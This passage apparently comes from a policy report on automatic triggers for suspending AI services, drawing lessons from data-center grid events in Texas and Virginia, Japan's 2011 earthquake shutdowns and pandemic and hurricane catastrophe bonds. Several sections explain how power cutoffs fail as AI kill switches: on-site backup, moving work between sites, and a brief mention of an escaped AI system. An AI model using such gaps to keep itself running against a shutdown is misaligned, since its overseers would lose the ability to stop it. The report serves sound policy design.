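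Kavulla, whose company sells electricity, had argued in 2025 that the paid program should not cut off data centers without notice, because their equipment can be worth billions of dollars. A day's warning is feasible before a forecast winter storm but not before several power plants fail at once, so the mandatory measures have to work with much less notice.

### Which Texas rules are final

The commission's standard conditions for sharing a connection with a power plant were already in force when it applied them to Crusoe. On September 18, 2026 it also adopted the Act's general standards for connecting large loads. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the final version dropped a non-refundable fee and gave developers longer to start drawing power.

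Procedures for some emergency orders were less advanced. In September, ERCOT was still seeking comments on draft rules for curtailing data centers that share a connection with a power plant, and for ordering others onto backup power. The drafts include a "Large Load Curtailment Manager" to carry out these cuts. In October 2025, the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025) listed remote curtailment equipment and the paid service as tasks separate from the connection standards, so the September vote may not have settled either.

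Nobody has yet tested these powers in a grid emergency on the scale of 2021. The Crusoe order shows that the regulator will impose a cutoff over a company's objections. It is still unknown whether ERCOT, working through utilities and data centers, can cut demand by hundreds of megawatts in half an hour.

### Ninety seconds in Virginia

PJM Interconnection operates the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Its territory includes northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers and where Dominion Energy is the local utility. Two weeks after the July 22 event, the two companies published preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a set of slides by Wharton and colleagues at Dominion (2026).

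At 7:56 that morning, a wire pulled loose from its fitting on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts. Protective equipment disconnected the line within three cycles, a twentieth of a second. It then reconnected the line several times to check whether the fault had gone, a common practice because many faults, such as those from lightning, clear by themselves. This one had not, so each attempt caused another short circuit. Dominion's timeline gives the sequence:

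- **7:56:09:** The line disconnects, reconnects at once and disconnects again.
- **7:56:25 to 7:56:30:** Each end of the line reconnects and fails.
- **7:56:33:** Dominion records a load loss of 2,970 MW as data centers switch to backup power.
- **7:57:25 to 7:57:30:** Final attempts fail, and the equipment leaves the line disconnected.
- **7:57:40:** Dominion records a second loss of 1,099 MW.

The first group of data centers probably disconnected because of the dips in voltage. Losing so much load raised the voltage on the surrounding lines, and PJM attributes the second wave of disconnections to this high voltage. The first group's protection systems had helped trigger the second group's. Unlike the magnet effect in stock markets, this did not depend on anyone anticipating a threshold.

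The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM puts the total at about 3,800 MW and Dominion at 3,869 MW. Some load may have returned between the waves. The preliminary accounts also differ slightly on timing, since PJM's reading had fallen by almost the full amount at 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. By either total, this was the largest sudden transfer of load that PJM has experienced, amounting to almost 4 percent of demand across PJM and 22 percent in Dominion's zone.

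The frequency rose to 60.092 Hz. PJM told power plants to reduce their output, and Dominion's equipment and operators lowered the voltage. PJM's imbalance between supply and demand was back within its limit in nine minutes, and the reliability standard allows 30. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour.

The data centers had disconnected themselves rather than being cut off by a utility. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that they "should not disconnect from the grid" over a fault that the protective equipment had cleared normally. Each data center's equipment had worked as intended, because the servers never lost power, but for the grid the event was a huge false trip.

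### The earlier event of July 2024

PJM already had evidence of the problem. On the evening of July 10, 2024, about 1,500 MW of data center load disconnected from the grid in the same area, and a similar amount did in February 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, investigated the 2024 event. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026), a POWER Magazine commentary by Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes NERC's findings.

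A device that protects a power line from lightning failed, and repeated attempts to reconnect the line produced six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted at most 66 milliseconds, but voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The customers' own equipment disconnected all of the lost load.

Most of that load, about 1,260 MW, stayed connected through the first two dips and disconnected on the third. Many data centers had a device that counted voltage disturbances and typically switched to backup power after three within a minute. This rule is sensible for a single building, since repeated dips may mean that worse is coming. But utilities routinely try to reconnect a faulty line several times, which could trigger the switch, and the utilities and data centers had not coordinated their settings.

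The reset rule made the event last longer. After the count reached three, the data centers stayed on backup power until someone reconnected them by hand, and much of the load did not return for hours. In the 2026 event, the load returned within 30 minutes.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load that left the grid | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
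| Time to recover | Frequency settled in 4 minutes | Imbalance back within its limit in 9 minutes |
| Return of the load | Most of it after hours | Within 30 minutes |

The second event involved about two and a half times as much load as the first and raised grid frequency roughly twice as much. Grid operators worry more about the trend than about either event alone. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing loads and expects to add as much as 30 GW by 2030. If the same share of this load disconnected at once in 2030, the loss would be around 15 GW.

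Data center companies had little reason to fix this themselves. As Savalia explains, switching to a battery costs almost nothing, while letting a server lose power can be very expensive. Companies therefore choose sensitive settings, and the grid operator deals with the result. Any AI trigger would need protection against the same problem if the company that sets it bears little of the harm from false trips.

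### Rules for staying connected

NERC issued a Level 3 alert about large computing loads on May 4, 2026, more than two months before the largest event. Level 3 is the most severe level, and NERC rarely uses it. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) lists the alert's seven "Essential Actions" for grid companies, which include collecting data centers' protection settings, simulating what happens if many disconnect together, recording how they behave during faults and setting up direct communication with their operators.

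The alert went to utilities, planners and grid operators but not to data centers, because data centers were not subject to NERC's standards. Recipients had to answer 33 questions by August 3 but faced no penalty for declining to take the actions in the alert. The Virginia data centers disconnected 12 days before the answers were due.

Binding rules require "ride-through", which means a data center stays connected during a brief disturbance. Texas regulators approved such a rule on July 9, and it took effect on August 1. It covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines that ERCOT cleared to start drawing power on or after November 15, 2025. Facilities that disconnect anyway could be ordered to leave the grid, according to *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (Webb, 2026). The rule also covers how facilities return to normal consumption, because a sudden jump in load can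 cause another disturbance.

Texas now wants data centers to stay on the grid during short faults, even when their own equipment would disconnect them, and to disconnect when ERCOT orders it in a firm load shed event. Losing load helps in a load shed event because power is short, but it makes matters worse during a fault, when there is no shortage. A data center therefore needs separate responses to a dip lasting milliseconds and an order it has half an hour to obey.

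The industry's main objections to the ride-through rule are its cost and its legal basis. The head of the Texas Blockchain Council, which opposes the rule's requirements, told Webb that compliance would cost its members between $500,000 and $1 million per megawatt. For a data center the size of Crusoe's, that would be $130 million to $260 million. She thought ERCOT should have studied alternatives, such as new transmission lines and generators. Other companies argue that ERCOT has no authority to regulate customers' equipment. But a backup power supplier's technology chief, who may gain from the rule, warned that a sudden loss of 2.6 GW in West Texas could take down the whole region.

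National rules are following more slowly. On July 16 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for computing loads by the end of the year. The set passed its final vote in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The first set does not include minimum ride-through requirements, which PJM expects in 2027. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026), an article by the chief engineer of the regional reliability body for Texas, reports that a NERC working group has proposed using the Texas rule as the baseline for those requirements.

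On November 16, PJM (2026) asked FERC to approve ride-through requirements for computing loads of at least 50 MW, starting January 16, 2027. Existing data centers would have a year to comply, so the proposal, unlike the Texas rule, would cover those that caused the July event. PJM says the requirements would have reduced that event's impact if the data centers had followed them.

### When many systems share a trigger

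The Virginia events were so large because many data centers responded in the same way. Savalia explains that companies had copied standard designs, including protection settings, from campus to campus. A setting that was harmless at one campus could be dangerous when many campuses used it.

Suppose a region has 60 data centers of 65 MW each, and a fault has a 1 percent chance of making any one of them disconnect. If they react independently, the average loss of load per fault is 39 MW, and it is practically impossible for all 60 to disconnect together. If they have identical settings and experience the same voltage, they may all stay connected or all disconnect. The average loss is still 39 MW, but one fault in a hundred disconnects all 3,900 MW. A regulator who tested each data center separately would see no difference between the two cases.

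AI services with a common trigger could fail in a similar way to what happened in Virginia, where the first shutdown created the conditions for the next. For example, three companies might each receive a million requests an hour and have a total capacity of 1.3 million each. If a trigger suspends the first company's model and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those companies will receive 1.5 million requests an hour. If the overload sets off their own circuit breakers, all three services will be down, although the original trigger applied to only one.

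Electrical engineers avoid this by coordinating protective devices. The device closest to a fault acts first, and the others act only if the fault persists after a short delay. Regulators could likewise have AI services reduce capability in stages, starting with the services most likely to be involved, and limit how quickly those services' customers can move elsewhere. Staging takes time, so it suits a developing power shortage better than a cyberattack that may finish in minutes.

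A sudden AI shutdown would itself affect the grid, because idle servers use much less electricity than busy ones. Dominion puts the maximum loads of its two northern Virginia data center areas at about 4,250 MW and 2,190 MW. If a trigger stopped enough computing there to cut this load by half within seconds, demand would fall by about 3,200 MW, more than in the first wave on July 22. Spread over 30 minutes, the same reduction would average about 107 MW a minute, which operators could match much more easily by turning down power plants.

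An AI trigger based on grid frequency also needs to distinguish low readings from high ones. When the frequency is low, reducing AI work can relieve a power shortage. In Virginia, the frequency was high because too much load had already dropped off the grid. A rule that reduced AI services whenever the frequency was abnormal would have removed more load and pushed the frequency higher. South Korea's stock-market sidecar avoids a similar mistake by blocking only program buy orders when the market rises and only program sell orders when it falls.

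### Cutting power without cutting AI capability

On July 22, about 3,800 MW of data center load left the grid, but the servers could keep working. Batteries take over within a fraction of a cycle while the generators start, and according to Savalia, the facility "keeps computing without dropping a transaction". PJM's readings showed the drop in demand for grid power but not how much computing had stopped.

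Under Senate Bill 6, a data center ordered to use backup power or curtail can comply by starting its generators, and its AI service may continue as before. This makes sense for an electricity law, which is meant to free up power for other customers. It would fail as a brake on AI, because the company could obey the order in full without reducing the model's capability.

The Crusoe order may make future AI data centers harder to stop from outside, because the more often a grid operator can interrupt a data center, the more its owner gains from not needing the grid. Chris Talley, co-founder of GridTracker, told Utility Dive that sharing a connection with a power plant now essentially requires backup that can carry the whole load for a meaningful time, although he called this an "untested assumption". White & Case suggests that the 30-minute rule could encourage long-duration energy storage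 and sites that run entirely off the grid. Crusoe's wider site already has 933 MW of off-grid gas turbines under construction.

Backup generators run out of fuel unless someone delivers more, and the Act does not excuse breaches of emissions rules. A long cut in grid power could therefore eventually reduce computing, but much too late for a trigger meant to act within minutes.

A company can also move work to other sites. Suppose it serves a model from four equal sites, each running at 70 percent of capacity. If one site loses all power, the other three can take over its requests and run at about 93 percent. Users might notice slightly slower answers, or no change. Training a new model is harder to move because it depends on thousands of closely connected chips. But if the company saves its progress regularly, an interruption delays training and forces the company to repeat some work, but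 it doesn't lose the model.

Conversely, reducing AI capability might hardly change a data center's power consumption. A company could suspend a dangerous model and immediately use the freed servers to run an older model or train a new one. The suspension might then do little to relieve an electricity shortage on the grid.

A trigger meant to reduce AI capability therefore has to act on the model, for example by refusing its requests or disabling its tools, at every site where the company runs it. Colgan and colleagues' doubts about cutting power to an escaped AI system apply even more strongly to a data center built to keep running without the grid. Electricity readings could still help inspectors check that a site had stopped working, but only if the readings included power from its own generators and batteries.

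## Trains and reactors in Japan's 2011 earthquake

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan triggered automatic shutdowns of high-speed trains and nuclear reactors. None of the high-speed trains carrying passengers derailed. An electric train stops when its power is cut, whereas AI models may keep running after their data center loses grid power. Three reactors melted down even though their automatic shutdown had worked, because a reactor still needs cooling after it stops.

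### How the trains got their warning

An earthquake sends out two main kinds of waves. P waves arrive first and cause small tremors, while the slower S waves cause the large sideways shaking that does most of the damage. At typical speeds of 7 km a second for P waves and 4 km a second for S waves, the S waves fall about one second further behind for every 9 km from the source.

East Japan Railway (JR East) had seismographs at 97 points along its tracks and the coast, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Train Derailment Accident in the premises of Sendai station* (2013). The system first used P waves to estimate the earthquake's location and size, and stopped trains wherever it expected damage. As a backup, S waves above a fixed limit triggered a stop. In both cases, substations cut the power to the overhead line, and equipment on each train detected the loss and applied the emergency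 brakes. *The Appliance of Science*, by Sawaji, Sasaki and Matsubara, gives the delay between the power cut and braking as about three seconds.

The P-wave method failed on March 11. The seismograph closest to the epicenter, on the island of Kinkazan, detected the first tremors at 14:46:39 but underestimated the earthquake and did not stop any trains. The first seconds of a giant earthquake can resemble those of a much smaller one. S waves on the island triggered the backup rule 24 seconds after the first tremors, when they passed 120 gal (120 cm/s²).

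Even this late trigger gave some warning. S waves take about 15 seconds to travel the roughly 60 km west from Kinkazan to Sendai, while an electrical signal arrives almost at once. Two trains running near Sendai at about 270 km/h lost power 12 to 15 seconds before the shaking there exceeded the limit for running trains, according to MLIT, Japan's transport ministry.

Those seconds alone did not slow the trains much. With a minute's warning, a train can slow from 320 km/h to about 70 km/h, according to JR East's then vice president, Maekawa (2020), in *JR東日本の取り組みについて*. That is just over 4 km/h per second, so the two trains were probably still doing more than 200 km/h when the shaking passed the limit. But the earthquake lasted more than two minutes, and Sawaji and colleagues report that the trains had slowed to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking arrived. This removed about 86 percent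 of their kinetic energy, which depends on the square of speed. A partial reduction can therefore prevent most of the harm, although the benefit of rate-limiting an AI service may be only proportional to the cut.

### What happened to the trains

The Japan Transport Safety Board counts 33 trains on the line between Tokyo and Shin-Aomori, ten of which were standing at stations. On the stretch with the most violent shaking, ten trains were running between stations, the fastest at 272 km/h, and all stopped without derailing. The only high-speed train to derail was a test train entering Sendai station with 13 staff on board. It had slowed from 72 km/h to about 14 km/h when two axles left the rails, and nobody was hurt.

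JR East had also reinforced its viaducts and fitted guides that kept a derailed train close to the track, so the automatic stop was only partly responsible for limiting the harm. Nobody knows how many trains would have derailed without the automatic stop.

Two other earthquakes show the limits of such a trigger. In 2004, a high-speed train derailed at about 200 km/h less than 10 km from an epicenter. At that distance, the P and S waves arrive only about two seconds apart. In March 2022, a train running at 154 km/h lost power, braked automatically and stopped before its driver felt the strong shaking. The shaking still derailed 60 of its 68 axles, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's 2024 investigation. Six of the 75 passengers had minor injuries, but stopping had made the derailment much less dangerous.

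JR East has since made its system faster. Seabed sensors can detect an offshore earthquake up to about 20 seconds sooner, and in 2023 JR East announced a better method of estimating magnitude for all 135 seismographs on its high-speed lines. It also began using public warnings from the Japan Meteorological Agency, the national weather and earthquake service. Each new source of data can also trigger the system by mistake.

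### False alarms

On August 8, 2013, the Japan Meteorological Agency warned of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake when the actual magnitude was 2.3, according to the Associated Press' *Japan gets major quake alert, but only minor shake* (2013). High-speed trains stopped shortly before 5 p.m., and all were running again by 5:15, *The Quake That Wasn't* reports. The agency's *８月８日16時56分頃の緊急地震速報の過大な震度予想の原因と対処について* (2013) traces the error to a faulty receiver that put the wrong time on a seabed sensor's data. Software then turned the data into noise, which the warning system treated as strong shaking.

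The false trip caused a delay of about 20 minutes. It also led the agency to stop using all five of its seabed sensors until it could fix the software, which it expected to take about a month. In the meantime, warnings of earthquakes near those sensors could come 2 to 12 seconds late, which made missed trips more likely.

Other errors had different causes:

- **After March 2011:** Aftershocks came so close together that the system often merged separate earthquakes and issued excessive warnings. The Japan Meteorological Agency (2014) reported no more such cases after October 2012, which it credited to its own fixes and to fewer aftershocks.
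- **August 2016:** A false warning of a magnitude 9 earthquake near Tokyo went out to railways and app operators. The railway company Keikyu stopped every train on its main line, according to The Japan Times (2016).
- **August 2025:** The agency briefly estimated a magnitude 4.6 earthquake at 6.4, as explained in the Japan Meteorological Agency's *令和７年８月18日08時33分の遠州灘の地震における緊急地震速報の処理について* (2025). When a sensor reading went out of range, the software held the last acceleration value for several seconds.

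The 2025 error came from a safeguard against bad data. The system calculates magnitude from how far the ground has moved. A constant acceleration *a* held for *t* seconds adds ½*at*² to that distance, so holding a value of just 10 gal for four seconds would add 80 cm of false movement.

By August 2013, the agency had made 31 errors in 135 warnings (23 percent), according to a news report archived as *08/08/2013(WED) 16:56 Nara, Japan M7.8 (False Alarm) NHK-BS1* (2013). After another mistaken alert in 2020, an agency official admitted that such incidents "reduce trust in the system", according to Bloomberg's *‘Overstated Magnitude’ Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge* (2020).

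Railways can accept this error rate because stopping trains costs them little. If a stop costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* when the danger is real, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of real danger exceeds *C*/*L*. Suppose a brief halt costs $1 million and a high-speed derailment costs $1 billion. Stopping is then worthwhile even if only one alarm in 500 is genuine. If suspending an AI service costs its customers $100 million and could prevent the same loss, more than one alarm in ten has to be genuine for the suspension to be worthwhile.

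### Why the reactors melted down

Three of the six reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant were running when the earthquake struck. They were set to shut down if shaking reached 135 gal horizontally or 100 gal vertically, according to the *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi* (2011) by INPO, a US nuclear industry body. The shaking reached 550 gal. Control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain a chain reaction, moved into the three cores automatically and stopped the reaction.

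But the chain reaction leaves behind radioactive atoms that keep releasing heat as they decay. By a standard approximation, a reactor that has run for months still produces about 6 percent of its full heat just after shutdown, 1 percent after an hour and 0.4 percent after a day. Unit 1 produced roughly 1,400 MW of heat at full power, so an hour after shutdown it would still have produced about 14 MW, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour.

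The earthquake had cut the plant's outside power, so emergency diesel generators started automatically to run the cooling systems. The first tsunami wave arrived 41 minutes after the earthquake. About ten minutes later, a wave of 14 to 15 meters swept over seawalls designed for 5.5 meters, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It flooded generators and electrical equipment, and Units 1 to 5 lost all alternating-current power. Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, so their operators could no longer read the water level in the reactors or tell whether the cooling was working.

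Unit 1 had a condenser that could cool the core without pumps. Operators had switched it off just before the tsunami because it was cooling the reactor too quickly. When the control power failed, some of the condenser's valves closed by design, presumably to contain a possible leak, which blocked the cooling. INPO reports that Unit 1 then went about 14 hours without added water. Steam-driven pumps supplied water to Unit 3 until about 36 hours after shutdown and to Unit 2 until about 70 hours after. Each then went more than six hours without added water. The fuel melted in all three reactors, hydrogen explosions wrecked buildings, and the government evacuated everyone within 20 km.

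The accident also disrupted efforts to restore power. At 15:30 on March 12, workers finished connecting a mobile generator to Unit 2 with a cable weighing more than a ton. Six minutes later, Unit 1's building exploded, and debris damaged the generator and the cable.

Without the seismic trip, the reactors would have lost cooling at full power, which would have been far worse. But the trip responded to shaking and could not protect the plant from the flood. A tsunami warning came three minutes after the earthquake, too late to move generators out of basements. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had earlier made trial calculations that gave flood levels similar to those of 2011, but it was still evaluating them when the disaster struck and had taken no extra precautions. One air-cooled generator on higher ground survived and eventually powered the cooling of both Units 5 and 6.

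### Could deaths, blackouts or market crashes work as well?

A leading indicator changes before the harm, and a lagging indicator changes after it. The same reading can be lagging in one place and leading in another. The S waves on Kinkazan came too late to warn the island but early enough to warn Sendai, because an electrical signal travels faster than the waves. An AI-driven cyberattack may travel over the same networks as the warning, so a report from the first victim can protect others only if the attack takes time to spread.

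The train trigger also benefits from a well-understood link between shaking and derailment, and the railway cannot influence the earthquake. The indicators suggested for AI compare poorly:

| Indicator | Warning before the harm | Link to the harm | Influence of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground shaking, for trains | Usually seconds | Well understood | None over the earthquake |
| Deaths, for AI | Only of further deaths | Unclear without an investigation | May control evidence about the cause |
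| Grid failure, for AI | Falling frequency can precede a blackout; a count of homes without power cannot | Clear for the power supply, unclear for the AI's role | Its data centers can affect the grid |
| Market crash, for AI | Only of later effects, such as forced sales | Unclear, since prices fall for many reasons | Its own news can move share prices |

Stopping a train protects it whatever caused the shaking, but most proposed AI triggers help only if the AI is responsible for the harm. A closer equivalent would protect an AI-run system from an outside emergency. For example, a water company could stop its AI agents from operating valves when a power failure makes their sensor readings unreliable, whether or not AI caused the failure.

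The disruption caused by a stop also depends on how long it lasts. Trains can restart once the shaking has ended and staff have checked the line, but it may take weeks to establish that an AI system did not cause a series of deaths.

### A safe state for AI

The Cabinet Secretariat's *Overview of Accident at the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station* explains that a reactor must be able to shut down, cool its fuel and contain radioactive material. For an AI system, a kill switch provides only the equivalent of shutting down, which is stopping the model. The equivalents of cooling and containment would be continuing any work that cannot stop and containing the effects of actions the model has already taken.

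Suppose AI agents adjust the infusion pumps of 400 hospital patients. When a trigger suspends the agents, the pumps keep their last settings, which are safe for an hour. If a nurse needs three minutes to check each patient, the checks take 20 nurse-hours, so the hospital needs 20 free nurses to finish within the hour. With five, the last patients would wait four hours. The hospital would have to hand patients over to nurses in groups before the agents stop, or have a simpler dosing program ready to take over.

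If an AI agent stops after changing the settings on half of a company's routers, the two halves may be unable to communicate. To stop safely, the agent would first have to complete or reverse the change. Containment would also require canceling the agent's queued commands and login credentials, so that nothing it had set up could keep running unsupervised.

Cyber defense is harder because the attack itself may set off the trigger and remove the defense just when the company needs it. The fallback needs its own login system and network, because one attack could otherwise disable both it and the agent, much as the tsunami flooded several of Fukushima's backup systems.

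The backup also has to last long enough. Fukushima's batteries were designed to last eight hours, but restoring power took much longer. A hospital that can manage without AI for one night may not manage for a month, so a suspension has to be no longer than the backup can sustain.

Gruetzemacher's rule that a failed circuit breaker should leave the AI disconnected is sensible for an agent that can attack other computers. Applying it to every function would be dangerous, as Unit 1's valves show. If a hospital's AI system loses contact with its controller, it should lose the ability to change drug doses, but its alarms for patients in distress should keep working.

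Staff also need information that does not depend on the suspended system. Workers at Fukushima took about 11 hours to confirm that Unit 2's cooling was still running. If the hospital's only list of patients on AI-controlled pumps is inside the AI system, nurses will have to search the wards for those patients.

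## Disaster bonds that pay out on death counts and storm readings

Insurers have already used death counts as automatic triggers. Parametric insurance pays when a published number crosses an agreed threshold, without requiring the customer to prove a loss. For example, a farmer might receive $10,000 if the nearest weather station records less than 100 mm of rain in a season, even if the crop survives. In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds that used deaths from disease as a trigger, and they are probably the best record of how a casualty count works in that role. Its bonds for Jamaica use the air pressure inside hurricanes, which forecasters know within hours but which is a less direct sign of harm than deaths.

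### The pandemic bonds

A catastrophe bond is a way of buying insurance from investors. They put up money for a few years and earn a high return, part of which is the insurance premium. They get the money back at the end unless the trigger is met, in which case some or all of it goes to the insured country.

Donors had been slow to pay for the response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so the World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility. Reuters' *World Bank launches 'pandemic bond' to tackle major outbreaks* (2017) reported that money should now arrive much faster. The facility's bonds raised $320 million, and the Bank arranged another $105 million of cover through swaps, private contracts that served the same purpose. Class A bonds covered influenza and coronaviruses, while Class B bonds, which were riskier for investors, covered coronaviruses, Ebola and several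 other diseases. According to Artemis' directory entry *IBRD CAR 111-112*, investors earned a premium, paid by donor countries, of 6.9 percent a year on Class A and 11.5 percent on Class B.

The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout:

- At least 250 cases.
- At least 250 deaths in developing countries, meaning those that can borrow from the Bank, which include China and Iran.
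- At least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.
- Confirmation of more than 20 percent of all cases.
- At least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries.
- Exponential growth in cases across the developing countries.

Class A also had a higher death threshold of 2,500, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, a summary of the prospectus.

All the conditions had to be met, so the slowest one determined when the money came. Extra conditions also make the trigger more likely to fail in a real emergency. If six independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of being met in such an emergency, all six will be met only 53 percent of the time.

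### Why Ebola did not release the money

An Ebola outbreak began in the east of the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018. By December, confirmed deaths had passed the level for a 30 percent payout on the Class B bonds, or $28.5 million. By June 2019 there were almost 1,400 confirmed deaths, enough for 60 percent, or $57 million, and the virus had reached Uganda. But the contract also required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and Uganda had four, so the bonds never paid out for Ebola.

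Another 16 deaths in Uganda would have met the condition on international spread while raising the death toll by only about 1 percent. The outbreak would still have had to pass the growth test.

*Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) defends the trigger on the ground that the bonds covered only epidemics spanning several countries, and argues that critics should have questioned that coverage rather than the details of the trigger. This is a fair reading of the contract, but it means the bonds could pay only after an outbreak had spread beyond its first country, when containing it is harder and money does less good.

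The facility had a separate cash fund, which a committee could release at its discretion. The fund provided $50 million for this outbreak in 2019.

### When COVID-19 did

Artemis and Euromoney's *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* record most of the steps that led to a payout for COVID-19:

- **December 31, 2019:** The 12-week waiting period starts.
- **About February 1, 2020:** China's death toll passes 250.
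- **February 27:** Iran reports 26 deaths, which makes it the second country above 20.
- **March 24:** The waiting period ends. Two days earlier, the World Health Organization (WHO) had counted 12,784 deaths worldwide.
- **April 9:** AIR Worldwide, the firm that checks the data against the contract, finds that cases are not growing fast enough.
- **April 17:** AIR's next report finds that the growth condition was met on March 31, and the bonds pay out.

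By then WHO had counted about 140,000 deaths, and 11 weeks had passed since it declared an international emergency.

The failed growth test is surprising because the pandemic was spreading rapidly in early April. The test combined cases across developing countries, and Artemis suggests that China's slowdown may have hidden growth elsewhere. Suppose weekly cases fall from 5,000 to 1,000 in one country and rise from a combined 1,000 to 2,000 in thirty others. The total halves, from 6,000 to 3,000, although the disease is spreading almost everywhere. An AI trigger that adds up incidents from many services could miss a new danger for the same reason.

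Investors lost all of Class B and 16.67 percent of Class A, the maximum for a coronavirus. Including the swaps, the payout came to $195.84 million. The facility divided the money among 64 countries, giving none more than $15 million, and finished transferring it by September 30.

Critics said the payout was too small and came too late. A G20 review of pandemic financing also attributes delays to complex trigger criteria. The World Bank points out that its poorest members had reported only 4,653 cases when the last condition was met, or 0.62 percent of the world total, so for them the trigger came early in the pandemic. But many of these countries could test few people, so their real share was probably higher.

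Investors already expected the loss by March 2, when some bids for Class B bonds were as low as five cents on the dollar, down from about fifty the week before. Prices in a panicking market are a rough guide to the likelihood of a loss, but the remaining six weeks probably delayed the decision more than they improved it.

The payout exceeded the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, but the Bank did not renew the insurance when it ended in July 2020.

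### Two hurricanes in Jamaica

Jamaica's bonds have a simpler trigger. A grid divides the island and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with a threshold for the air pressure at the center of a storm. Lower pressure generally means stronger winds. If a storm's center crosses a box with a pressure at or below that box's threshold, the bond pays at least 30 percent of its value, rising to 100 percent for the most intense storms.

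Hurricane Beryl passed 15 to 20 nautical miles south of Jamaica on July 3, 2024. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Beryl* (Beven, Fritz and Alaka, 2025), the official US record of the storm, gives its central pressure as 959 millibars (mb) at 18:00 UTC and 960 mb six hours later. The two boxes on its path required pressures of 950 and 940 mb or lower, according to Artemis' *Jamaica battered by hurricane Beryl, but IBRD catastrophe bond appears safe*, so the $150 million bond paid nothing. A neighboring box required only 960 mb, so if Beryl had passed slightly farther north at the same pressure, Jamaica would probably have received at least $45 million.

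Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, with a landfall pressure that the National Hurricane Center estimated at 892 mb (*Hurricane Melissa Tropical Cyclone Update*, 2025). Three days later, the government announced that its catastrophe bond had triggered (Bloomberg, *Jamaica Catastrophe Bond Has Now Triggered, Government Says*, 2025). On November 7, the World Bank (2025) confirmed a full payout of $150 million, and Jamaica had the money by December (You, *Beryl Missed, Melissa Paid*). The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane* (2026) gives the Hurricane Center's final figures for deaths and damage.

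| | Beryl, July 2024 | Melissa, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pressure at or near Jamaica | 959 to 960 mb | 892 mb (live estimate) |
| Deaths in Jamaica | 4 | 45 |
| Estimated losses in Jamaica | $995 million | $8.8 billion |
| Bond payout | None | $150 million |

Melissa did about nine times as much damage as Beryl, but the payout was zero for Beryl and the maximum for Melissa. This mismatch between damage and payout is called basis risk. Part of it comes from the threshold, since a difference of one millibar can change the payout by $45 million. Part also comes from the choice of indicator, because central pressure is mainly a sign of wind, and flooding caused three of Jamaica's four deaths from Beryl. An intense storm could also cross a box at sea, do little damage on land and still trigger a payout.

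Another parametric insurer, CCRIF, did pay for Beryl. It covers Caribbean governments and feeds storm data into a model that estimates losses from wind and storm surge. CCRIF (2024) calculated that it owed Jamaica $16.6 million. A separate rainfall policy brought the total to about $26.6 million, according to *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* (Ahmed and Rambarran, 2024). A model can account for more causes of damage than a single reading can, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

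A contract also has to specify which version of a reading counts. The Weather Network's *305 km/h* gives Melissa's landfall pressure as 897 mb, 5 mb higher than the live estimate. Payouts on some older catastrophe bonds were delayed for weeks until a revised storm track was available, whereas Artemis reports that Jamaica's bond uses data available almost immediately. The result is quick and final, though it may be slightly wrong. That compromise is much harder to accept for death counts, because the revisions can be enormous.

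### Why death counts lag

A death enters the official count in stages. Someone is infected or injured and may die days or weeks later. A doctor or coroner certifies the cause, a local office reports the death, and a national or international body publishes it. Later reviews add or remove cases.

In early 2020, people who died of COVID-19 typically died about three weeks after infection, and only then could their deaths be recorded. The growth test added more delay because it used two weeks of data, from March 31 to April 13. AIR dated its report April 16.

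How much harm a delay allows depends on how fast the harm is growing. If deaths double every *d* days and take *ℓ* days to appear in the count, the number of people who have died or are already going to die is about 2^(*ℓ*/*d*) times the published figure. With a doubling time of four days and a lag of 28 days, the multiple is 128, so a trigger set at ten deaths would fire when about 1,280 people had died or were going to. If a faulty medical AI instead killed one person a day, the same lag would add 28 deaths to the ten. A death count is therefore a poor trigger for anything that spreads like an epidemic, but it may be useful against a fault that causes harm at a constant rate.

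Death counts lag even when the disaster is over in a day. CEDIM's *Hurricane Melissa*, an early report on the storm, put the toll at just over 50, while the final figure for the region was 95. The Hurricane Center did not add one of Jamaica's four deaths from Beryl until May 2025, ten months after the storm.

### Deaths that go uncounted

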